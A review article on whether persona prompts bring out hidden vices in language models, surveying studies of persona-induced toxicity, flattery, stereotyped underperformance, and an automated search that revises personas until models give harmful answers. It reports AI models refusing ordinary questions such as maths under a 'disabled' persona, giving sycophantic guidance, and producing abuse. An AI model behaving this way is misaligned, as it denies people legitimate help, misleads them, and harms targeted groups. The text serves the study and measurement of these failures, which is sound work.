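# Do personas bring out hidden vices in language models?

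## What is a persona prompt, and when is a vice hidden in a model?

A persona prompt is text that makes a language model write with the manner and views of a particular character. The character, or persona, may be a real person, a fictional figure or a type such as "a good person". Companies use persona prompts to give chatbots a name and a tone, and social scientists use them to imitate survey respondents. Some personas also make an otherwise polite model abusive, prejudiced or dishonest. The bad behaviour may have been in the model all along, or the model may just be good at playing parts. Whether these explanations differ depends on what "in the model" means.

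*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and the paper applies the word to dispositions such as evil or humour. For persona prompts, the relevant meaning is narrower, namely a character whose voice the output takes on. Persona conditioning means supplying any text that has this effect, whether an instruction, a biography or just a hint about who is writing.

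### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they train a network to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that the network needs to know how to multiply to continue a worked multiplication, and needs some model of the people arguing to continue a forum argument. A base model has no fixed manner, so it will continue an advertisement as an advertisement and probably a threat as a threat. Developers can already get a crude assistant from it by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

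Developers make that reply dependable through post-training, which adjusts the network so that what it writes in the Assistant's turn matches their preferences. OLMo-3, an open model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, went through three steps: supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers; direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. The default assistant is the helpful, polite character that appears after post-training when nobody has asked for another. Marks and colleagues regard it as one of many characters that the model learned in pretraining.

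A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer of a product. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in the company's own apps, which supplies recent information and encourages certain habits, such as discussing topics factually. Updates to it do not apply to the interface programmers use, so a researcher who tests a model there may see slightly different default behaviour than app users do. Businesses also write their own system prompts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines default behaviour as behaviour "absent other instructions" and lets businesses replace it, within limits, with a persona.

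### Ways of supplying a persona

The most direct way to write a persona prompt is to name someone. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to tell the model to speak exactly like a given person, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali, and to copy that person's style and words. They also used the same template with generic characters, such as "a good person" and "a bad person". A generic character has no biography, so the model's picture of a particular individual cannot explain the result.

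Demographic identities are also common. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found gender in 25, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17. A typical instruction tells the model that it is a person from New York City. Other studies in the review used first-person lines such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", which strictly describe the user and do not assign the model a character. The two formats can produce overlapping responses, but a change in how a model treats a mother is a different finding from a change in how it writes as one. A prompt can also imply an identity without stating it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of demographic prompt, one of which gives only a name, "Ms. Garcia".

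A system prompt can supply a persona indirectly by giving the model a job with a goal. It might put the model in charge of a vending machine and tell it to keep the shelves full and make a profit, without describing a personality. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and, as if it were a human shopkeeper, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

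Value profiles state what a character cares about. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) wrote a prompt, such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", for each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. They then gave seven models yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality. The models agreed more with conservative political views when the profiles stressed tradition and security, or status and achievement, than when they stressed independence or concern for others. Studies of people show the same pattern, but the prompts had not mentioned politics. A prompt can therefore bring out traits that usually go with the ones it states, which makes persona conditioning both interesting and risky.

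The weakest kind of conditioning is a cue about an author. A question that opens "Since we only use ten percent of our brains" resembles text from a particular sort of source, even though it contains no instruction. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of Alpaca, an early chat model, to predict better than chance whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written any of it. They suggest that the classifier was responding to the style or the false assumptions of the question.

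### Three senses of "latent vice"

A latent vice is a bad tendency that a model does not show by default but can represent or be made to show. This definition covers three quite different situations.

The weakest is a *capacity*, meaning that the model can represent the vice and write it. Marks and colleagues gave a base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The model continued the story by having David write a deliberately lukewarm reference, which required some grasp of ambition and petty betrayal. Writing a convincing villain on request is evidence of capacity, and so is a pattern in the model's activations that tracks cruelty or deceit.

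A *susceptibility* is a vice that light context brings out without asking for harm. To show one, a researcher has to compare the model's behaviour on the same innocent task with the persona, without it, and with a neutral persona as a control, and check that neither the task nor the persona requests the behaviour. Many experiments don't meet this standard. Deshpande and colleagues, for example, mostly asked for "something bad" about a country or a group. That request already contains part of the harm, so a persona's effect there lies somewhere between capacity and susceptibility.

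A *habit* is a vice that the model shows unprompted in some ordinary conditions, even if its average behaviour looks good. The best evidence comes from records of real use. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in 37,657 conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude. According to a passage from the study quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found it in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The model did this without being told to play a flatterer. A test that left out those two subjects would have made the model look less sycophantic than it was.

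Safety researchers make a related distinction between capabilities and propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Under these definitions, capacity is a capability, while susceptibility and habit are propensities that differ in what it takes to trigger them.

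Showing that a model can do something is very weak evidence that it does so habitually. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Almost any capable model can write a persuasive bigot on request, including one that never produces bigotry unasked, because it needs some representation of prejudice to recognise it in a forum post or write a novel about it. A persuasive bigot is therefore about equally likely whether or not the model has the habit. The inference works only from habit to capacity, since a model that habitually produces bigotry must be able to produce it.

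Susceptibility says more about habit, though how much depends on a quantity that persona experiments rarely measure. The overall rate of a vice in use is

P(vice) = Σ P(c) · P(vice | c),

where the sum runs over contexts c, P(c) is the share of conversations in which a context occurs, and P(vice | c) is the rate of the vice within it. An experiment with an assigned persona estimates P(vice | c) for a context that the experimenter chose. If a persona produces abuse half the time but turns up in one conversation in 100,000, it adds five abusive conversations per million. If the context is a common job title, the same laboratory result is alarming. Tests of default behaviour have the opposite gap, since they sample one context, or a few, and leave the rest of the sum unknown.

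### How researchers score the outputs

All of these comparisons need a way to judge how bad a text is. Much of the early work used toxicity classifiers, especially Perspective API. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for how rude, hateful or abusive it is likely to seem. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service to help websites moderate comments. By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to help evaluate their models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

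The main weakness of such classifiers is that they judge words without context. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service scored short texts with no information about who was speaking, to whom or why. This is a serious problem for persona research, because a villain's line in a story gets the same score as an insult to a user. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are, rather than the severity of the toxicity. Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and later studies found that the service disproportionately flagged African-American English. A persona that shifts a model's dialect could therefore raise its toxicity score without making the content worse.

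Scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark also changed. Two persona studies from different years may therefore have different results because the classifier changed, and after December nobody will be able to rerun the older study. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed point of comparison. They find no current replacement that has both a clearly stated definition of toxicity and citable versions.

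Researchers increasingly use a second language model as the judge, giving it a rubric and asking for a verdict or a grade. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini score responses from 0 to 100 for traits such as evil, then compared its grades with those of people and of another model. A judge can use context that a toxicity classifier misses, and it can grade flattery or bad advice as well as abuse. But it also has biases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, lists sensitivity to answer order and style, and a possible preference for text from related models.

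Judge models can also be inconsistent. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models the same answers in English and in five translations. On advice about regulated matters such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers unsafe, unlike the other judges. Command-A called nearly everything safe, so its safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but it scored only 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). The judges were more reliable on violence and other overt harms. A judge's finding that a persona is openly abusive therefore deserves more trust than its finding that a persona gives subtly bad advice.

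Refusal rates are easier to collect. The researcher counts how often a model declines a harmful request or, as Deshpande and colleagues did, how often it complies, since ChatGPT could refuse a request on one try and answer it with abuse on the next. But refusing is not the same as being safe, and a good reply to a worrying question often gives careful help. *TrustGPT* (2023), an early benchmark, treated refusals as in line with human values, so a model that answered nothing would get full marks. If a persona lowers the refusal rate, the model is answering more often, but the rate doesn't measure how bad those answers are.

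Researchers mostly measure truthfulness and skill by accuracy on questions with known answers. But a wrong answer has several possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge, it may be accurately portraying someone who lacks it, or it may have failed to produce the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the case of a base model that cannot reply in the form a test requires, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability being tested.

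Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to separate tendency from ability. They wrote questions easy enough that ability should not matter, each with three options: one for a model biased in one direction, one for a model biased in the other, and one that no strongly biased model would pick. More ability never hurts on a test, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. A reckless gambler and a person too frightened to take any bet both lose money. Their model of success is accordingly a hill:

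P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the question, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. If no amount of the tendency is too much, u goes to infinity and the formula becomes the usual curve for ability. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion and readiness to answer without knowing. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendency and ability together predicted it better than either alone.

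## How much more toxic does a model become when it is given a persona?

Deshpande and colleagues ran the first large test of this question on ChatGPT. In March 2023 they told gpt-3.5-turbo, the version then available to developers through an API, to speak as each of 90 personas, and collected 504,450 outputs. Sixty-nine of the personas were historical figures (politicians, dictators, journalists, businesspeople and athletes). Twelve were ordinary names with a country attached, such as "Yumi from Japan". The other nine were generic characters, seven of them openly unpleasant, such as "a bad person" and "a hateful person".

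The researchers gave the model two tasks under each persona. In the first, it had to say something about a country, religion, race, profession or other subject, including verbs such as "walking". They sampled five answers for each pairing of persona and subject and kept the highest toxicity score. In the second, the model completed 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. The researchers also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic remarks instead of declining.

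| Persona | Toxicity of remarks about a subject | Share of toxic requests answered | Toxicity of sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
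| Athletes | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |

The study is best known for its finding that a persona can make ChatGPT "up to six times" more toxic, but that figure comes from the top of the range. "A bad person" scored 0.62 against 0.11 for no persona, a ratio of 5.6, and "a terrible person" scored 0.64, a ratio of 5.8. These high scores are hardly surprising, because the prompts told the model to copy a bad or terrible person. The ratio was 3.6 for dictators and 1.4 for businesspeople, while "a good person" cut the score almost in half. A ratio of six doesn't mean that the abuse was six times worse, because the scores don't measure severity.

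Individuals within a category also differed a lot. Among male politicians, Nelson Mandela scored 0.13 and Richard Nixon 0.35. To see whether reputation explained such gaps, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the probability that each persona was "good" or "bad". It often declined to answer, so they asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The probability of "bad" had a correlation of 0.7 with the persona's average toxicity, so a linear relationship with reputation would account for about half of the variation between personas (0.7² = 0.49). This is roughly what one would expect if a model learns about a person from its training text and then writes as that person might, although one model gave the probabilities and another wrote the toxic text.

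A persona's way of speaking probably affects the score too. Journalists scored well above democratic politicians, and one of the most toxic published examples is a profane rant about children in the voice of Hunter S. Thompson, an American journalist known for his abrasive style. A good imitation of Thompson would score high regardless of how the model represented his character. The target doesn't have to be a person, since a complaint about walking in the voice of the publisher Andrew Breitbart scored 0.64.

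Taking the worst of five answers raises all of these scores. If one answer in ten is abusive, the chance of at least one abusive answer in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Taking the worst answer also widens the gap between personas, because each refusal leaves one fewer answer to choose from. Without a persona, the model answered 13% of toxic requests, so five attempts would yield 0.65 answers on average. As "a bad person" it answered 96%, which would yield 4.8. The highest score among nearly five answers will tend to exceed the highest among one or none, even if the answers are equally toxic on average.

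The sentence completions avoid this problem because the researchers sampled each only once. "A nasty person" still scored 5.9 times as high as no persona, but the ratio fell to 1.8 for dictators and 1.2 for businesspeople, so most of the effect of naming a real person disappeared.

### Persona or request?

The two tasks also differ in what they ask for. The main results on the first task came from negative requests, so a toxic answer could be due to the persona, the request or both. If T(p, r) is the average toxicity under persona p and request r, the effect of the persona is

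T(p, r) − T(none, r),

with the request held fixed. For negative requests and "a bad person", this is 0.62 − 0.11 = 0.51. To find out whether personas bring out abuse that nobody asked for, one needs the same subtraction for a neutral request.

Deshpande and colleagues found that, averaged across personas, answers to the neutral prompt "Say something about" had a toxicity of 0.17, compared with 0.28 for "Say something bad about" and 0.32 for "Say something toxic about". Over 8% of the answers to the neutral prompt scored above 0.5, and the highest reached 0.90. The model was therefore sometimes abusive without being asked to be. But the paper doesn't report a score for the neutral prompt without a persona, so we can't tell how much of the 0.17 the personas added. Seven of the 90 personas (7.8%) were openly unpleasant characters, and if most of their answers to the neutral prompt scored above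 0.5, they could account for nearly all of the answers above that level.

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for other models. They translated most of the same personas and all six requests into Chinese and tested Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They asked the models about 240 social groups and collected about 1.48 million answers. For every group and request, they divided each model's toxicity with a persona by its toxicity without one, and took the median of these ratios.

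The results varied widely by model. In Qwen, "a hateful person" multiplied toxicity by about 9.4 when the request was for something toxic. In DeepSeek, "a nasty person" multiplied it by more than 10, even for some of the milder requests. Hunyuan refused more often than the others, and its ratios mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. In Ernie, "a dreadful person" raised toxicity more than fortyfold when the request was "Say something *good* about" a group. Ernie's default score was close to zero, however, and a rise from 0.005 to 0.2, for example, would be fortyfold without making the typical answer very toxic. Still, the request was for praise, so the hostility must have come from the persona.

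Liu and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how much each part of the prompt changed the score. In DeepSeek, personas from a group of early dictators raised the score by almost 0.40 compared with no persona, while changing the request from neutral to "toxic" raised it by about 0.07. "A good person" had almost no effect in any of the four models, but "a normal person" raised toxicity moderately. The same persona had raised it slightly in ChatGPT. Telling a model to speak as an ordinary human may be enough to move it away from the default assistant's unusually polite manner.

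A persona can make a model's answers more toxic even when it also makes the model refuse more often. The generic characters made refusals less common in Qwen and Ernie. They made DeepSeek refuse more often, but the answers it did give were much more toxic. Counting only refusals would have made DeepSeek seem safer with a persona.

Models also vary widely in how they respond to the request without a persona. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, put similar requests about 34 groups to nine models without assigning any of these personas. Some requests were plain, and others used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around safety training. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b produced no hate speech in 1,836 attempts each, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced it 1,253 times. A later version of gpt-3.5-turbo produced less than half as much hate speech as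 gpt-3.5-turbo had in the study that Becker and colleagues were repeating. The 2023 persona results may therefore not hold even for later versions of the same model.

### Which groups receive the abuse

Deshpande and colleagues found that, averaged over all personas, remarks about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 for toxicity and remarks about Africans 0.10. Men also drew more toxicity than women, though bisexual and asexual people fared worse than heterosexual people. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona simply releases the hatred in a model's training text, because then the groups that receive the most abuse online should also receive the most from the model.

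The researchers suspect that the human feedback OpenAI used in post-training caused the differences in toxicity between groups. If the people who rated answers saw and penalised many insults about Africans but few about Northern Europeans, the model would have learned to avoid the first kind more thoroughly. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the Chinese results partly support it. The four models refused most often on sensitive categories such as race, disability or religion. In three of them, remarks about ethnicity and disability were less toxic than remarks about people from particular regions. DeepSeek's most toxic answers as "a nasty person" were about younger sisters (0.92) and middle-school students (0.86), groups that developers have little reason to single out in safety training. Sexual orientation is an exception, with both many refusals and high toxicity.

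Some of the toxicity may come from the characters themselves. When ChatGPT spoke as a dictator, its remarks about former colonial powers were more toxic than its remarks about other countries, although the requests did not mention politics. The dictators included Mao Zedong and Idi Amin, and a model imitating them has obvious material for attacking those powers. An average over personas mixes this role-play with whatever biases the model has under every persona.

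### Personality traits, real people and fictional villains

Most of the personas so far are either famous or openly nasty, but personality traits allow a finer test. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used HEXACO, a psychological model with six traits, and wrote prompts for the high and low ends of each. They gave these to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, along with 1,199 of the more challenging openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They reported the average score, which avoids the worst-of-five problem.

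Low agreeableness was the only trait that raised toxicity substantially in all three models. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 in GPT-4o-mini, from 0.21 to 0.32 in Llama and from 0.26 to 0.37 in Qwen. High agreeableness lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.11. On openings that the researchers had not chosen for toxicity, low agreeableness raised Llama's score from 0.03 to 0.15, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 0.03 to 0.05.

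The twelve personality prompts mostly made the models less toxic. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and prompt, the score on the challenging openings was lower than with no personality. Whether a model becomes abusive therefore depends on which character it is given.

Giving a model a persona with a vice can lower its toxicity score. People low in a trait called honesty-humility tend to be manipulative and self-important, and the models portrayed them with lavish flattery. With this persona, Llama's toxicity score on the challenging openings fell from 0.21 to 0.12. Toxicity scores alone would make the persona look safer than the default assistant and hide its insincerity.

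Comparisons with the default assistant also don't show whether the model is more toxic than the person it is imitating. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to political posts as 1,186 real users of X, and compared the replies with what those users had written. Sometimes the models received only a user's political leaning, and sometimes a nickname, a short biography and a sample of past posts.

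With the fuller description, the models took the user's side more reliably but sounded less like the user. When DeepSeek imitated Republican-leaning users, about 45% of its replies took the Republican side with only the label and 95% with the posts. For politically neutral users, adding the posts reduced the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%. The added detail also made the replies more toxic. Nudo and colleagues call this exaggeration, meaning that models amplify a person's most noticeable traits, and they found more of it for right-leaning users than for left-leaning ones. A high toxicity score for an imitated person, whether Nixon or a stranger on X, is therefore poor evidence about that person.

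These experiments mostly measure a model's first reply, when the persona is probably near its strongest. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and placed safety questions at ten points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At the start, models with a persona were more likely than those without one to comply with harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. As the conversations went on, the models with personas portrayed their characters less faithfully, refused more of the harmful requests and came to resemble the models without a persona.

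Newer models are also rather poor at playing immoral characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model scored each performance, deducting points for departures from the character's traits. Average scores were 3.21 for the paragons, 3.14 for the flawed but good, 2.71 for the egoists and 2.62 for the villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, with villains scoring only slightly lower than egoists.

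The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often substituted crude aggression. This study measured acting, not toxicity, but poor acting may account for some of the toxicity in persona experiments. A model that played a soft-spoken schemer as someone who shouts insults would get a higher toxicity score than one that played him well.

### Value-laden personas on controversial topics

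*When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, tests for harm that a toxicity classifier could miss. Each request is a statement about a controversial topic, taken from a debate website or the news, and each persona is someone with strong values. Neither has to mention abuse. For example, the researchers regard a religious traditionalist's argument against same-sex marriage as a legitimate opinion, but they count the answer as harmful if it goes on to demean gay people.

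A judge model gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 1, based on UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include respect for diversity and a commitment to human rights. It also scored faithfulness, or how well the answer expressed the persona's values. The researchers tested five open models by default and with a persona, then again after two kinds of retraining.

| Model | Harm by default | Harm with persona | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after preference training |
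|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.357 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

All five models looked fairly harmless by default and much more toxic with a persona. Qwen3-14B had the lowest default score, but with a persona it was almost level with Gemma3-4B, which had the highest. Default behaviour was therefore a poor guide to behaviour with a persona.

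These figures do not describe typical personas. Shen and colleagues found that their initial topics and personas usually failed to produce harmful answers, so they had an automated system revise both until GPT-4o-mini gave a harmful answer or the system reached a limit. It succeeded for 47% of the debate topics and 55% of the news topics. Someone who gave a chatbot an ordinary religious or political persona would presumably see harmful answers much less often.

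The search also changed the personas. An initial persona might be described only as someone for whom religious belief is important. One finished persona leads a national paramilitary group and considers hesitation in the face of disorder treason. Shen and colleagues describe the harm as coming from legitimate personas and requests that are not malicious. That description fits the requests, but a persona like this one already contains much of the harm. The main confound in the 2023 experiment was the request for something bad, and here the persona partly reintroduces the same problem.

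The search targeted only GPT-4o-mini, but the finished prompts also worked on five models from three other families, so they are unlikely to have exploited a quirk of one model. More plausibly, all of these models respond to an extreme character in a similar way.

The harm scores hold up reasonably well. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers in the search and judged them, so Shen and colleagues gave 1,472 of the answers to four models from other developers to judge. These models marked between 70% and 92% as harmful. Three people also labelled a sample of 60 answers. They agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 93% of those it had called harmful, and considered 24% of the persona answers it had called safe to be harmful, so if anything it was lenient. These checks don't show whether UNESCO's principles define harm correctly, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people can criticise the principles as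 liberal and individualist.

Some values led to harmful answers more often than others. Among the debate topics, the search succeeded in 72% of cases about power and 60% of those about tradition, but only 38% for universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and 33% for stimulation. Power and stimulation had only about 75 cases each. Each case included one persona who held the value and one who rejected it, and a harmful answer from either counted as a success. Some of the harm under universalism may therefore have come from personas who rejected it.

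### What retraining changed

Shen and colleagues then tried to train the models to give less harmful answers without ignoring their personas. They had a model rewrite the harmful answers to respect the UNESCO principles while keeping the character's point of view. In one version, they trained the five open models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. The second version added direct preference optimization, with the original answers as the ones to avoid.

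Fine-tuning removed between 39% and 63% of the increase in harm scores that the personas had caused. It worked best on Qwen3-14B, whose score fell from 0.616 to 0.245, still more than nine times its default. Preference training reduced that score further, to 0.196, and also helped Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but it made little difference to the smaller Gemma model.

Part of the improvement came from the models playing the character less faithfully. In Qwen3-14B, faithfulness dropped from 0.842 to 0.635 after fine-tuning and to 0.580 after preference training. The default assistant is safer than any of the retrained models, but this is because it ignores the persona, with a faithfulness score of 0.176. In Qwen3-8B, however, fine-tuning lowered the harm score from 0.420 to 0.268 and left faithfulness almost unchanged. Retraining did no obvious damage elsewhere. The two Gemma models became slightly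 less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts and slightly better at following precise instructions.

The researchers also trained models with adjustable settings for safety and adherence to the persona, each from 1 to 5. With adherence at its maximum, raising Gemma3-12B's safety setting from 1 to 5 increased its safety score from 0.377 to 0.792 and lowered its adherence score from 0.946 to 0.747. If safety is one minus harm, the harm score at the highest safety setting was about 0.21, roughly half the same model's score after ordinary fine-tuning, at a similar level of faithfulness. The settings worked less well in Llama3.1-8B, whose average safety score moved only from 0.76 to 0.80 across the full range.

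A model with a low-safety setting is an obvious target for misuse. Shen and colleagues argue that its lowest setting is no worse than the original model with the same persona. When they left the harmful answers out of the training data, the safety score at the least safe, most faithful setting rose from 0.406 to 0.689, but the adherence score fell from 0.939 to 0.775.

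## Do personas bring out prejudice that nobody asked for?

A user who tells a model to answer exam questions as "a physically disabled person" has not asked for bad behaviour, as they would have with "a bad person". If the model answers worse with this persona, the obvious explanation is that the model itself supplied the link between disability and failure. That would be much better evidence of a latent vice than abuse from a model playing an openly nasty character.

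In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested this with 19 personas defined by disability, religion, race, gender or politics, giving each about 4,200 questions from 24 datasets. Most of the datasets were multiple-choice exams in subjects such as law, chemistry and world history, but one consisted of Python programming problems and another tested reasoning about sports. Their main model was the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They used three wordings of the persona instruction and ran each three times, so every score is an average of nine runs. They also tested a neutral "Human" persona, whose accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the model without a persona.

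### The physically disabled persona

When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether a physically disabled person or an able-bodied one is better at maths, it replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. But when they told it to be a physically disabled person and gave it a maths question, it said it could not answer because of its disability. When they told it to be an able-bodied person, it answered the same question correctly. In other refusals, the disabled persona said it could not do legal research or read a text about the sociologist Émile Durkheim.

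On average, the disabled persona scored 33% lower than the able-bodied one, and the difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. This is a relative drop,

(A_able − A_disabled) / A_able,

where A is accuracy. If the able-bodied persona got 60 questions out of 100 right, the disabled one would get about 40. The largest drop, 62.5%, was in high-school world history, which has no obvious connection with physical ability.

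Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. In the example with 100 questions, that would be about 35 of its 60 errors. It would have answered 40 of the remaining 65 questions correctly, or 62%, which is about the same as the able-bodied persona's accuracy if that persona never refused. The example's numbers are invented, but they show that open refusals could explain nearly all of the gap for this persona.

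With many other personas, the model mostly made mistakes by answering wrongly rather than refusing. Refusals caused 49% of the errors for "a religious person" and 35% for an atheist, but less than 11% for the personas defined by race, gender or politics. When Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas on only the questions that both had attempted, they still found large gaps. For example, a Donald Trump supporter scored 39% lower than a Barack Obama supporter on college mathematics, though the size of that gap is uncertain because the dataset has only 99 questions and the comparison used a single run. Wrong answers are harder to catch than refusals, since the model shows its working as usual and never mentions the persona's supposed limits.

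Many of the gaps match familiar stereotypes. The religious persona scored 56% lower than the atheist in college physics, and the Trump supporter scored 27% lower than the Obama supporter on moral scenarios. The man, woman and Caucasian personas did about as well as "Human" overall. The physically disabled and religious personas each scored more than 35% lower than "Human", but a persona that was both did better than either one alone. The researchers suspect that when only one of the identities would keep the model from answering, the other makes up for it.

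### Other models, and instructions not to stereotype

Gupta and colleagues report bias in 80% of personas for the June version of ChatGPT-3.5, 80% for Llama-2-70B-chat, 100% for the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. These percentages are not quite comparable because the criteria differed. For the June model, a persona counted as affected if its accuracy fell significantly on at least one dataset. This standard is lenient, since if each of the 24 datasets had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, a persona with no real effect would still have a 46% chance of counting as affected (1 − 0.975²⁴). For GPT-4-Turbo, 5 of 12 personas had an overall accuracy significantly different from that of "Human", in a single run with one wording.

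GPT-4-Turbo was still less affected. Its largest drops between paired personas were about 20%, compared with more than 60% for the June version of ChatGPT-3.5, and most of the disability gap was gone. But the newer November version of ChatGPT-3.5 was more biased than the June version.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias from the June model by adding a sentence to the persona instruction. They tested two pairs of personas on four datasets each. The table gives the average relative drop across the four datasets.

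| Added to the persona instruction | Disabled compared with able-bodied | Religious compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 53% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| Don't let stereotypes influence you | 33% | 44% |
| Refusing is not acceptable | 26% | 46% |
| Treat the role as equal to any human | 25% | 59% |
| A relevant profession, such as "historian" | 6% | 1% |

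Telling the model not to stereotype removed only about a fifth of the gap. The effect also varied by subject, with one such instruction cutting the disability gap from 37.5% to 5.9% in college mathematics but increasing it from 26.1% to 32.9% in college physics. Perhaps the model did not identify its assumptions as stereotypes, just as it had denied making them when asked.

Naming a profession worked far better. "A physically disabled historian" did almost as well at history as an able-bodied one. But a developer can only use this remedy if they know the subject in advance. A general version that made the persona "an expert in the subject" left the average disability gap at 50%.

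### Did the prompts ask for it?

One of the three persona instructions was that responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Another was to stay true to the persona's characteristics, and the third was to stay true to the nature of its identity. All three imply that the identity should affect the answers, so the model may have been following instructions. The success of the professions supports this reading, because a historian can be expected to know history. The wording also affected the size of the bias. With one of the three instructions, the disabled persona's average drop grew from 40% to 53%.

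This objection explains why the model adjusted its performance to the persona, but not why it performed worse as a physically disabled person. The able-bodied persona had the same instructions and no profession either. An accurate imitation of a physically disabled person would also not claim that the disability prevents arithmetic. That assumption must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. The objection does show that the experiment measured the model's assumptions under instructions that invited it to use them, so a persona prompt that only sets a name and a tone may have a much smaller effect.

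A second doubt concerns where the refusals came from. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining, human feedback in post-training or a filter the developer added later could have produced them. If a developer trained a model to be wary of sensitive identities, a refusal could be misplaced caution instead of a low opinion of disabled people.

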